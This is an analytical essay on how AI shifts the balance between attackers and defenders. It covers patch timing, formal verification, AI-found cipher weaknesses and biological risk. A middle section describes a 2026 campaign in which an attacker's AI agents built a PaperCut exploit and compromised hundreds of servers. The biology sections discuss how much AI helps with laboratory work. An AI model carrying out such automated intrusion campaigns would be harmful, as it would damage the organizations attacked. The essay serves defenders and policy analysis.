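Which row to use depends on how attackers behave. If they find victims at a steady rate, the harm depends on the number of system-days, and patching twice as fast roughly halves it. If one attacker tries every system on day 1, the harm depends only on how many systems are unpatched that day, and patching twice as fast lowers that number by only 3 percent. To protect half the systems from that attacker, their owners would have to patch them within a day.

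The formula also underestimates how long the last systems take to patch. It fits the first month of the 2025 data fairly well, predicting that 38 percent will be unpatched on day 28, compared with the 35 percent that Qualys found. But it predicts that fewer than one of the 10,000 systems will be unpatched after a year, whereas Qualys found 9 percent. If 900 systems stay unpatched all year, the rest follow the 20-day pattern, and an exploit appears on day 1, the year's exposure is 581,000 system-days, more than half of it from the 900. Patching the other systems twice as fast would cut the total by 23 percent, while getting half of the 900 onto the normal schedule would cut it by 26 percent.

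Qualys found a similar pattern for Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool. The average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 36 percent of that exposure came before anyone had disclosed the flaw, so faster patching could not have reduced it. Another 19 percent came in the first 23 days after disclosure, and 44 percent came later, after the organization had patched more than half of its machines.

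### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and businesses use to manage printing. On August 27, 2026, it published an advisory about two serious flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise, a security company that uses decoy systems to observe attacks, traced what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did after the advisory.

The attacker started with an empty workspace on the afternoon of August 31, four days after the advisory. The attacker's AI agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used an open-weight model from DeepSeek. They compared the old and new versions of PaperCut, built and tested an exploit, and broke into a real server in Australia in just under four hours. They took full control of that organization's network about two hours later.

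The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. They stole login details from 280 of the servers but got full control of only 12 organizations' networks.

The attacker hadn't yet followed up at many of the victims when GreyNoise last looked, so the 12 shouldn't be read as a 3 percent success rate. Where the agents did gain full control, they took between five minutes and two and a half hours. Some of those organizations had never installed patches for two Windows flaws from 2021. In at least one case, a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a server, stopped the attack completely.

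Failed first attempts gave the other targets only limited protection. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second account based on files that the attacker left exposed, describes a list of 291 failed targets sorted by what had gone wrong. The attacker's software could retry each one up to 100 times. Blackpoint found no new exploit technique. AI mainly reduced the human work of building, debugging and repeating the attack across hundreds of systems.

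The main campaign started on the fifth day after the advisory. If customers had patched half of the remaining servers every 20 days, 84 percent would still have been vulnerable when it started. If they had patched half every 10 days, 71 percent would have been. To get below 10 percent, they would have had to patch half of the remaining servers every 1.5 days, which is much faster than any sector in the table patches its servers.

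### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

Almost half of the compromised servers, 204 of 440, belonged to schools, colleges and other educational institutions. Another 21 belonged to charities and religious groups and 13 to libraries and archives. GreyNoise thinks schools make up so much of the list because many of them buy PaperCut, rather than because the attackers targeted education. But the list also fits Murphy and Stone's main argument about "trailing-edge organizations", which spend little on security and install patches late.

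In their account, many such organizations escaped serious attacks because breaking into them wasn't worth the effort. A break-in needed skilled people at several stages, and the few who had the skills had better targets. A small firm could therefore reasonably spend little on security. AI makes that choice riskier by replacing much of the skilled labor, letting less skilled people attack, and making it harder for police to identify attackers by their habits and tools.

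A small clinic can then become worth attacking even though its defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best practice won't be enough, because exploits will also arrive sooner.

In a 2025 British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Businesses with a policy may not always follow it, and some without one probably get automatic updates anyway. Still, the figure suggests that many businesses haven't decided who should install a patch or when.

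Murphy and Stone also note that much of the damage from an attack falls on others, so organizations have less reason to prevent it. The WannaCry ransomware caused losses of more than $4 billion but earned its creators only about $250,000. A hospital that compares the price of patching with its own likely losses leaves out the harm an outage would do to its patients and neighboring hospitals.

The PaperCut campaign supports the claim that attackers will now reach organizations that few of them bothered with before. It supports the prediction about damage less strongly, because GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or hand the access to others. Someone still has to decide what to do with the 395 victims, and if that work stays slow, many small organizations may suffer a break-in with few consequences, at least at first.

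### Ways to shorten the wait

Automatic updates remove the need for anyone to approve each patch, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now recommends them as the default. SQ Magazine reports that the agency republished its guidance on May 1, 2026, the same day it warned of a coming "patch wave" as AI finds more flaws. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the guidance makes exceptions for safety-critical systems. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover many of the hospital machines that already wait longest for patches.

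Hosted services avoid the wait because the software maker installs each fix once for every customer. Customers of PaperCut's cloud version, for example, have no PaperCut server of their own to patch. But a successful attack on the host could reach all its customers at once. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48 percent of breaches involve a third party, such as a supplier. If the host has good security, hosting is therefore a better choice for a small library than for a bank that can patch its own servers in hours.

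Isolation can protect a system before a patch is ready to install. The hospital can block outside access to a vulnerable server, or put a filter in front of it, and wait for the next maintenance outage. Suppose the owners of the 10,000 systems isolate 70 percent of the unpatched ones on the first day. An attacker who arrives then can reach about 2,900 systems, compared with 9,300 if the owners had only patched twice as fast. Isolation can't protect a website that must stay open to the public, and it does less against an intruder already inside the network. Filters can also miss an unfamiliar version of an attack. Even so, most organizations can isolate a print server from the internet with little disruption.

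Isolation may be the only quick option for devices that no longer get patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC wants organizations to replace such equipment or bring it back into support, especially if outsiders can reach it. A hospital that can't replace all its scanners this year can still check which ones need a network connection.

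Governments have also shortened their deadlines. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off less serious ones. CyberScoop lists four questions that set the priority: whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. If all four answers are yes, agencies must fix the flaw within three days, Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives the other deadlines as 14 days, 60 days and the next planned upgrade.

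The rules for agencies take effect on December 7, 2026, after 180 days to prepare. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for US government use, set the same date for matching rules for its suppliers, so there are no results yet. CISA encourages other organizations to follow the agency rules but can't order a private hospital to comply.

Cyber Essentials, a security certificate backed by the British government, sets a 14-day limit for installing patches. The Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) calls the limit a hard requirement and warns that firms seeking the certificate may be unable to patch fast enough. The certificate is voluntary for most businesses, so the organizations that patch most slowly may never apply for it.

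In the PaperCut campaign, an institution that used most of a 14-day limit would have patched too late. A three-day limit counted from the advisory would have expired on August 30, a day before the attacker started work. However, the US rules apply the three-day limit to a flaw only once attackers are known to be using it. If this attacker was the first, the PaperCut flaws would have met that condition only after the break-ins began. To be safe, an agency would have had to act on the other three signs, all of which it could have checked on August 27.

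Organizations rarely act that early. In 2025, they fixed 12 percent of instances of a flaw before CISA listed it as exploited, down from nearly 17 percent the year before. They also can't treat every flaw as urgent. Qualys counted 48,172 new vulnerabilities in 2025 and found attackers using only 357 of those that could be exploited remotely and had a public working example. Ranking flaws by risk still makes sense, but the ranking has to predict which flaws AI could exploit within days, before attacks begin.

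### When hurrying causes the harm

Installing patches faster can cause outages. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and millions of them crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update the same day, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days in some organizations. The update changed how CrowdStrike's software detects attacks and didn't patch a flaw, but a faulty patch that installs automatically everywhere at once could do similar damage.

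More frequent updates give more chances for a failure. If each update has a 2 percent chance of stopping the hospital's records system, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is 22 percent with monthly updates and 65 percent with weekly ones. The real increase should be smaller, because each weekly update changes less and is easier to undo.

A large organization can limit the damage from a bad patch by installing updates in stages. If it updates 100 of its 10,000 systems and waits a day before updating the rest, a bad patch breaks 100 systems instead of all of them. Delaying the other 9,900 adds 9,900 system-days of exposure, less than 4 percent of the 279,000 in the earlier example. A clinic with only one server can't stage its updates, so it needs the software maker or a larger customer to have tested the patch first.

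The hospital can work out roughly how long its own tests are worth:

longest worthwhile test, in days = expected loss from a bad patch that testing would prevent / expected loss from attacks per day of waiting

Suppose a patch has a 2 percent chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and testing would catch the problem. The expected loss from skipping the test is $10,000. If each day without the patch brings a 0.1 percent chance of a $5 million break-in, waiting costs $5,000 a day, so the hospital should test for no more than two days. When attackers needed weeks to build an exploit, the first days of waiting cost almost nothing, so a long test was usually the right choice. During a campaign like the one against PaperCut, the daily chance of a break-in might be 1 percent, which would justify only about five hours of testing. If isolating the server cuts that chance by 90 percent, the hospital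 can again test for up to two days.

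## Find where defenders can prove safety instead of searching for flaws

The hospital has to weigh the need to test a patch against the risk of attack only because its document program had a flaw. For some parts of a program, the company can prove in advance that flaws of a certain kind don't exist. An attacker can then search those parts with any model and any budget and find no flaws of that kind. Each attempt has zero chance (p) of finding one, so the chance of finding one in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is also zero for any n.

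Testing can't give this assurance. Axiom, a company that verifies software, describes a flaw in Orchard, a system for private cryptocurrency payments. The flaw went undetected through four years of testing and audit until a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models.

### A specification, a program and a proof

Suppose each scanned document can carry a caption, and the file states how long the caption is. The document program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the caption. If the program uses the stated length without checking it, a caption that is too long spills into neighboring memory, which is a common kind of memory flaw. The function below limits the length to the memory set aside. It is written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs about them.

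```lean
def safeLength (claimed room : Nat) : Nat :=
  if claimed ≤ room then claimed else room

theorem never_too_long (claimed room : Nat) :
    safeLength claimed room ≤ room := by
  unfold safeLength
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl room
```

The first two lines are the program, and `Nat` means a whole number from zero up. The next two are the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It requires the result to be no greater than the room, for every claimed length and every amount of room. The rest is the proof, which covers the program's two cases. If the claimed length fits, the program returns it, and it is no greater than the room. Otherwise the program returns the room, which is no greater than itself. Lean checks every step and rejects the theorem if any step fails.

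Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years, but the proof covers them in two cases.

A program that always returned zero would satisfy this specification, but every caption would disappear. The company needs a second theorem stating that any caption that fits keeps its full length.

### How cheaply each side can check its work

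An attacker can check an exploit by running it. One success proves that it works, and a model can use each failure to improve the next attempt. A defender with a new patch has to show that no input can still trigger the flaw and that every legitimate input still works. Passing tests can't fully establish either, because an untested input might still fail. In a test by OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, AI systems fixed only 70 to 94 percent of the flaws they had found.

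Machine-checked proofs give defenders a test of their own that takes little effort to run. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, which makes it much easier to trust than the model. The company can therefore accept a proof that no person has read, as long as people have read the specification.

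The attacker's test is less useful for some flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic flaws, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools tend to miss these flaws because they rarely cause a crash. Suppose the hospital's record system shows one patient's file to another patient. An attacker who gets the wrong file knows the attack worked. But a model searching for such a mistake gets little guidance until it works out who should see which files. The hospital already knows those rules and can write them down as a specification.

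### What proofs cost

The usual example of how much work proofs used to take is seL4, an operating system core that keeps programs apart. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that its proof covers functional correctness, meaning the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or about two lines of C per person per working day. At that rate, the document company would need about 4,600 person-years to verify its two million lines.

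Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a much larger effort. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The libraries already had fuzzing tests, small programs that feed inputs to one part of a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the test program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V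 chip. Within those limits, each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines for each line of C, which usually compiles to several instructions, and it establishes far more than the absence of crashes. The new proofs are therefore much longer relative to the code, and they prove less. Their length matters less when a model writes them and a program checks them, because the work then takes mainly computing time rather than years of expert effort.

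Claude also found and fixed hundreds of mistakes that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads a common type of file. These fixes help everyone who installs them. The proofs help fewer people because they cover RISC-V machine code, and most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM chips. The hospital's computers run different machine code, which the proofs don't cover.

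The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on proofs for x86 programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that follows one program from start to exit. The work is harder than on RISC-V, partly because the standard code that programs rely on is more complicated. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the x86 version the team faced, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version. But the team started in mid-September and published its first results on October 30, so the hospital may not have to wait long for proofs for the kind of chip it uses.

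In a more ambitious project, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the messaging app Signal's unmodified code protects messages in several ways (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). For example, someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read that user's earlier messages. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and apply to the machine code for ARM chips, the kind in most phones. A checker verifies the proofs, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip that the proofs rely on.

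### A cheaper guarantee from the programming language

A company that can't prove much about its code can still rule out many memory flaws by choosing a memory-safe language. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and the program stops if it tries to read or write outside the space set aside for its data. An overlong caption would cause an error instead of giving an attacker control. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in marked parts of the code, so those parts need extra care.

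*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 percent of all vulnerabilities to memory errors. That figure fits large C and C++ programs, such as browsers and operating systems, better than it fits websites, where mistakes in permissions matter more.

Google's experience with Android is the best evidence that changing the programming language works. In November 2025, Google reported that memory flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent, as its programmers moved new code to memory-safe languages. They had found one memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which they fixed before release, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But even if the true rate were five times higher,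 it would be only a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. Google also had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C and C++ changes, so the safer language may save money.

Writing new code in Rust reduces the number of new flaws but doesn't remove old ones. In the earlier example, the document company added 100 flaws a year and found half of its hidden flaws each year, so the number of hidden flaws leveled off at 200. If 70 of each year's 100 new flaws would have been memory flaws and Rust prevents them all, the number eventually levels off at 60. The company still has to find the old flaws or rewrite the code that contains them. It could start with the code that reads files from strangers, which may be a small part of the program.

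Rust can also make proofs easier. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes an attempt to translate all 92,000 lines of Rust in the Linux kernel into Lean. No feature of the language stopped the translation, and 27 of the 28 failures had the same cause, so one fix can resolve all 27. But most of the kernel's tens of millions of lines are still in C.

### What a proof leaves out

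A checker can't tell whether a specification describes what people want. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example in which researchers asked a model to translate a false statement into Lean. The statement was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the resulting theorem is true, but only because it never applies.

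This kind of mistake is common when nobody reviews what the model writes. In one cited study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 percent of the total meant the same as the original, so about a third of the accepted statements were wrong. In another, leading models' formal descriptions of real software systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the code. One model, asked to describe a database's code, largely reproduced the appendix of a research paper instead.

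Both results concern models that write specifications, so they don't weaken proofs that rely on specifications experts have checked. Engineers can also test a formal description by running it beside the real system. Anthropic's project included a new interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were in unusual cases that the team already knew about.

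A correct specification may still leave out part of the computer. Anthropic's proofs don't cover programs that run several tasks at once, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. Leip assumes that the program runs on a particular processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

Specifications also often omit timing. Suppose the hospital's door lock checks a six-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. Someone who measures how long it takes to reject a guess can learn how many leading digits were right. The lock always gives the correct answer, so it meets a specification that covers only its answers. A proof can rule out this leak only if the specification covers timing and the chip behaves as the proof assumes.

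Attackers can also go around the verified part. In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. According to Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain met its specification, and the attackers got in through the systems people used to operate those components. Stolen passwords cause the same problem. A theorem that only someone with a doctor's password can open patient records is still true when a thief opens them with a stolen password.

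*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, another verification company, argues that easily produced proofs could spare defenders the race to patch each new flaw. This seems plausible for a well-defined component but much less so for a whole hospital, because so much of what attackers use lies outside any one program.

Proofs help only partly with old software. Claude worked from machine code, so nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language. In principle, a model could examine an abandoned program the same way. But if the program has a flaw, the proof will fail, and the hospital will still need someone to write and install a fix.

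Software that changes needs new proofs. If the document company releases a version every week, it has to check each week that the old proofs still hold and repair those that don't. The contest to verify Rust's standard library now runs thousands of proofs as part of its automatic tests, according to Tautschnig's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*.

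Verified code is easiest to get into use when a software maker can replace one component for everyone. Researchers and students spent years writing and verifying HACL*, a cryptographic library. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that Firefox and Linux use code from it. People who use Firefox or Linux didn't have to choose that code or know that it existed.

### Count attack routes instead of lines of code

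The share of code that proofs cover can be a misleading measure of protection. Suppose the document program has 300 flaws an attacker could use, and 210 of them are memory flaws. If the company proves memory safety for the code that contains 80 percent of the memory flaws, it removes 168 flaws, but an attacker who needs only one can still use any of the other 132.

The company might gain more by proving a much smaller part correct. It could run the code that opens files inside a sandbox, with no access to the hospital's network or other documents. If the company proves the sandbox correct, an attacker who takes over the file-reading code gets only the document that carried the attack. All 300 flaws remain, but most are worth little to an attacker. seL4 is useful for the same reason, since programs running on it can reach each other only through its small core. Schell recommended this kind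 of design in 1979, but proofs were then too expensive for almost anyone to follow the advice.

An estimate of how much verification helps defenders should list the routes an attacker could take to what they are protecting, and count those that pass through a verified part. Suppose malicious documents account for 40 percent of successful break-ins at hospitals, stolen passwords for 35 percent, and flaws in other equipment for 25 percent. A perfect sandbox for documents would prevent at most 40 percent of these break-ins, and fewer if some attackers switched to another route.

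### When using a key is far cheaper than breaking it

Cryptography gives defenders an even larger advantage than proofs do, because a small amount of work by the user can force an attacker to do an impossible amount. AES-128, a version of the most widely used cipher, uses a 128-bit key. A laptop with the key can decrypt a patient record in a fraction of a second. An attacker without the key would need about 5 trillion years on average to find it, even with a million computers each trying a trillion keys a second.

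Even if AI made the attacker's computers a thousand times faster, the search would still take about 5 billion years. Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and barely changes the user's. Speeding up both sides equally changed the results a lot in the models of patching, but it makes no practical difference here.

Attackers usually look for mistakes in the software that uses a cipher, and Claude Mythos Preview has found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. Defenders can rule out many of these mistakes with formal verification. But the proofs for Signal and similar software assume that the underlying ciphers are strong, which no one has proved. Trying every key would take trillions of years, but a mathematical shortcut might take much less time.

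Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no such shortcuts. People trust AES mainly because experts have attacked it for more than two decades without breaking it. AI weakens this kind of evidence, since a model can solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) reports that AI, alone or with people, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026.

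### What Claude found in HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described several new attacks that Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK's designers intended it to stay secure even against quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

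The other attacks were on weakened versions of ciphers. A cipher like AES scrambles a message by repeating the same step, or round, several times. Researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn the full cipher's safety margin.

| Scheme | What the attack breaks | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | The small version of HAWK, in full | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
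| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen messages | As many messages, but 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages | Under 2^30 messages and an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2^70 pairs of messages | Practical to run |

None of these attacks threatens a system in use. The attack on AES needs the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 messages of the attacker's choosing, and it doesn't work on the full ten-round cipher. HAWK is only a candidate for a US standard, and its larger versions are still impractical to attack.

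For HAWK-256, however, the new attack needs about 67 million times fewer steps than the old one. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. By the same ratio, the old attack would have taken about 28,000 years. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys could restore its strength, but the scheme would lose much of its appeal.

The search took 60 hours and about $100,000, and the person directing it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The AES attack cost about the same. A government, a large criminal group or a standards body can easily afford this. The first two could keep what they find secret, but the standards body can run the same search before anyone depends on the scheme. SIKE, an earlier candidate, also failed during review, when researchers found a way to break it in an hour on a laptop. Defenders get the most from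 an automated search during review, because they have nothing to replace if the scheme fails.

The HAWK attack was also easier to check than the AES attack. It runs from start to finish, so anyone can test whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is far too large to run. Mythos Preview developed it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. People who judge a cipher's safety margin have to consider such attacks, even though criminals can ignore them. AI could therefore give reviewers more results than they can check, much as open-source maintainers now receive more reports than they can handle.

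CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well models attack ciphers, suggests that AI may soon match the best published attacks and exceed them in places. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) calls the results early but worth watching. One reason for concern is the speed of improvement, since Anthropic says that a year earlier the models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. Little-studied ciphers are probably at greater risk than AES, because people may have missed easier weaknesses in them.

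### Replacing a broken scheme

A flaw in a widely used cipher would be much harder to fix than the one in the document program. Someone has to design a replacement, experts have to study it, and every system that exchanges messages has to support it before anyone can switch off the old one. NIST asked for more signature schemes in 2022 and was still reviewing candidates, including HAWK, in 2026. That search is part of a nearly decade-long effort to standardize quantum-resistant schemes.

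People may be slow to respond even to a known weakness. In 2005, researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that a file hasn't changed. Others carried out a working attack in 2017, and NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

A new cipher also can't protect data that an attacker has already copied. The attacker can store encrypted records and wait for a way to read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this problem. The data are at risk if

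years to replace the scheme + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break it

Suppose the hospital needs eight years to replace its encryption, its records must stay secret for 30 years, and someone breaks the old scheme in year 20. The hospital finishes 12 years before the break. But an attacker who copied records just before the change could read them in year 20, even though they should have stayed secret until year 38. AI may shorten the time until someone breaks the scheme more than it shortens the time it takes to replace it in every device.

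Using two schemes together reduces the risk, because an attacker has to break both. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing within ten years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that time is 0.01 percent. Signal combines an older method with a quantum-resistant one when two people start a conversation. The schemes should depend on different mathematical problems, but one capable model might still find weaknesses in both.

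The chance that someone breaks a standard cipher in a given year is probably small, but the loss would be very large because millions of institutions use the same few schemes. To take invented figures, a one in 10,000 chance per year of a $1 trillion loss gives an expected loss of $100 million a year. Institutions can reduce that loss by buying systems that let them change ciphers with an ordinary software update. If a broken cipher is built into a medical device's chip, the hospital may have to replace the device.

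## Apply the same steps to biology

When the threat is an infectious disease, the fix is usually a vaccine or a drug, which someone has to test in people, make in large enough quantities and get to each person separately. The questions from the software estimate still apply, but the defender's slow steps take longer, and the attacker has slow steps too.

### Which steps are research

*An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) points out that the AI capabilities that create a danger in biology could also help defenders. Models could speed up the design of drugs and vaccines, flag unusual patterns of disease, and help determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The table compares the two sides in general terms. Its last column is a judgment, since nobody has measured most of it.

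| Step | Kind of work | What a model can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: design | Research | Some of it |
| Attacker: get materials | Physical, under the eyes of suppliers | Little |
| Attacker: laboratory work | Physical skill | Advice, more than the work itself |
| Defender: detect the outbreak | Sampling, research | Analysis, not taking samples |
| Defender: design a vaccine | Research | Nearly all of it |
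| Defender: test it in people | Trials | Planning and paperwork |
| Defender: manufacture it | Physical | Planning |
| Defender: approve it | Permission | Preparing and checking documents |
| Defender: deliver it | Physical, coordination | Scheduling |

An attacker in biology needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, whereas a software attacker can rehearse on a private computer. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think these requirements are still serious obstacles for novices. AI-designed proteins also often fail to work as intended, so both attackers and defenders have to test them in a laboratory.

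Defenders can't count on much of a head start with specialized biological tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3 percent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. General-purpose models are better protected. In 2025, several AI companies added stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop weapons.

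### The argument that attackers are ahead

Bengio and colleagues cite RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), which concludes that biology currently favors the attacker. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes its reasoning. Four of the five asymmetries it identifies favor attackers:

- A pathogen multiplies by itself, while a vaccine has to go through trials, approval, manufacture and delivery.
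- Causing an outbreak costs far less than preparing for one, and the cost of preparing never ends.
- Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and many possible variants, and can also choose the time and place.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while a single failure by defenders could lead to a global catastrophe.

The fifth favors defenders. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better equipment and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. RAND expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI improves.

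The strongest of these arguments is about how fast a pathogen spreads, because few software attacks grow without further effort from the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also relies on this argument, saying that cures would lag behind engineered pathogens and that many viruses still have no cure.

The argument about failure is the defender's dilemma again, and it is weaker in biology. A failed attempt can expose an attacker to the police, and a secret laboratory is much harder to restart than a program. Defenders also haven't lost when an outbreak begins, because health workers can still find and isolate infected people. Counting pathogens overstates the defenders' task, since one air filter can remove many kinds.

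RAND describes these asymmetries but doesn't measure them, so its study can't show how large the attacker's advantage is or how long it will last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense, according to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt 1)*.

In the formula H = N × p × L, most of RAND's points concern L, the loss from a successful attack. AI's effect on the number of attempts (N) and their chance of success (p) depends heavily on how much it helps people in the laboratory.

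### What AI adds to laboratory work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on this question (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks, chosen as safe stand-ins for the work of making a virus. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher.

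| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row, and the difference in the second just misses the usual standard for ruling chance out. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered their chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

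AI did seem to help people get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The AI group also requested its first materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often got details wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Written tests give a very different impression. Bengio and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices, but only on written questions and computer tasks. Such tests can show whether AI helps with planning and design, but not whether a beginner can keep cells alive for a week.

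The laboratory results are out of date because the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those tested. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that held the AI group back, but they can't give a beginner manual skill. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that laboratory work is hard than evidence that AI still adds little.

There is less evidence about experts. They already have the practical skills, so good advice or a better design might help them more than it helps a novice. AI research assistants can now usefully support leading scientists and have rediscovered findings those scientists had not yet published. Bengio and colleagues report an unresolved debate over whether harmful uses of AI mainly help people who already have expertise or enable people without it. Experts' gains should mostly help defense, because far more experts work on medicine than would ever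 attack anyone, but a single expert attacker could still do great harm. The Axios article *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) cites the lead author on a RAND plan for preventing AI-assisted attacks, who said AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

### How long a vaccine takes

In 2021, the leaders of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, endorsed the 100 Days Mission. According to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021), the mission aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of detecting a pandemic threat.

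The Covid-19 vaccines took more than three times as long. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days to reach US authorization:

| Stage | Completed in 2020 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | January 13 | 2 |
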